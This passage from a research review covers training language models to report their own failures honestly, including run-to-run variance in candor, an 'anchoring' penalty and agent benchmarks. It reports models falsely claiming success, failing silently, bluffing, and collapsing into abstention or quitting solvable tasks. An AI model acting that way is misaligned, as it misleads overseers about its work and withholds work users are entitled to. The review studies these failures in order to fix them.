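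Even smaller differences had large effects. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues kept the random choices the same and changed only how the computer split up its calculations, which alters tiny rounding errors. Candor ranged from 18.6% to 84.8% across six runs. In another experiment, they saved a half-trained model and continued its training ten times with different random attempts. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the share of failures that each of the ten models admitted ranged from 11% to 88%.

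The cause seems to be that nothing in training specified when the model should admit a failure. The same thing happened with the harmless phrase "Thanks for the question." When models had learned the phrase without a rule for when to use it, some dropped it and others used it up to 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt showed whether to use it, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

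The spread also appeared in a second model family, in a different puzzle and in a 7-billion-parameter model. There was also a large spread in a 32-billion-parameter model that reported failures because its prompt asked it to, but its success rate varied a lot too. Smaller tests with two other model families, Gemma and Phi, didn't show a large spread, so the problem isn't universal.

To hold the habit in place, Feng and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but only on well-formed answers that failed. They call this anchoring. The table gives the standard deviation of candor between runs:

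| Model and task | Spread without anchoring | Spread with anchoring | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, Countdown | 0.189 | 0.089 | Lower |
| 7 billion parameters, Countdown | 0.281 | 0.090 | 6.9 points higher |

In the smaller model, anchoring made candor more consistent but not much more common on average. Part of the added consistency came from slower learning, since models that have changed less also differ less from one another. But at the same average success rate, candor still varied about a third less among anchored models than among ordinary ones. On a shortest-path puzzle, anchoring lowered the success rate by about 8 points.

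The larger model did better on every measure. False claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of its failures, and silent failures from 21% to 2%. These results come from 19 pairs of runs, which is a lot for this field, but they cover only one model and one task, so they don't show that anchoring stops having drawbacks as models grow.

A similar penalty couldn't stop a model from collapsing into abstention when the reward was pushing it to abstain. The reward here has no such consistent effect on candor, so the penalty has less to counteract.

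Anchoring can preserve only habits the starting model already has, and if that model bluffs, anchoring will help preserve the bluffing. A direct reward for reporting failures can strengthen a weak reporting habit, as Feng and colleagues confirmed in experiments with code, but it can't restore one that has vanished from the model's attempts. A developer using both could anchor the model first and add the reward while the model still admits some failures.

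If candor can range from 26% to 90% across runs of the same training recipe, as in these results, a single run can make a poor recipe look good. Several of the results above rest on only one run.

### Tests on agents

There is little evidence on whether these methods work for agents that spend hours on a task. Among the new objectives, the closest test is GracefulRL's, which used mazes and Minesweeper games where the agent had to act safely instead of just saying "I don't know". The researchers had too little computing power to try it on coding agents or long tasks. Feng and colleagues used mostly short puzzles, while Che, Gao and Pan and their colleagues used questions that need a single answer.

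OpenAI trained a much more capable model to confess, but described the work as a proof of concept that used relatively little computation. Barak and colleagues want to include confessions in all of the company's reinforcement learning, which would presumably cover agents. Neither account reports results for agents that work for hours. A confession about a long task would be harder to judge, because the agent might have taken hundreds of actions and the judge would have to know which ones mattered.

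*Bench2Robust* (2026) trained tool-using agents on tasks that included some they couldn't complete, but it gave them no reward for stopping correctly. An agent earned up to 1 point for finishing a task and up to 0.3 for getting part of the way. If it handed a solvable task to someone else too early, it lost the reward for finishing. Written rules required it to stop once it had run out of options.

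This keeps the pressure to succeed, and the partial credit gives the agent something to learn from on tasks it can't yet finish. Without partial credit, every attempt would have earned the same reward on 38% of the training tasks. But *Bench2Robust* doesn't claim that its agents learned when to stop from the reward, so it can't show whether credit for stopping would have helped them or taught them to give up.
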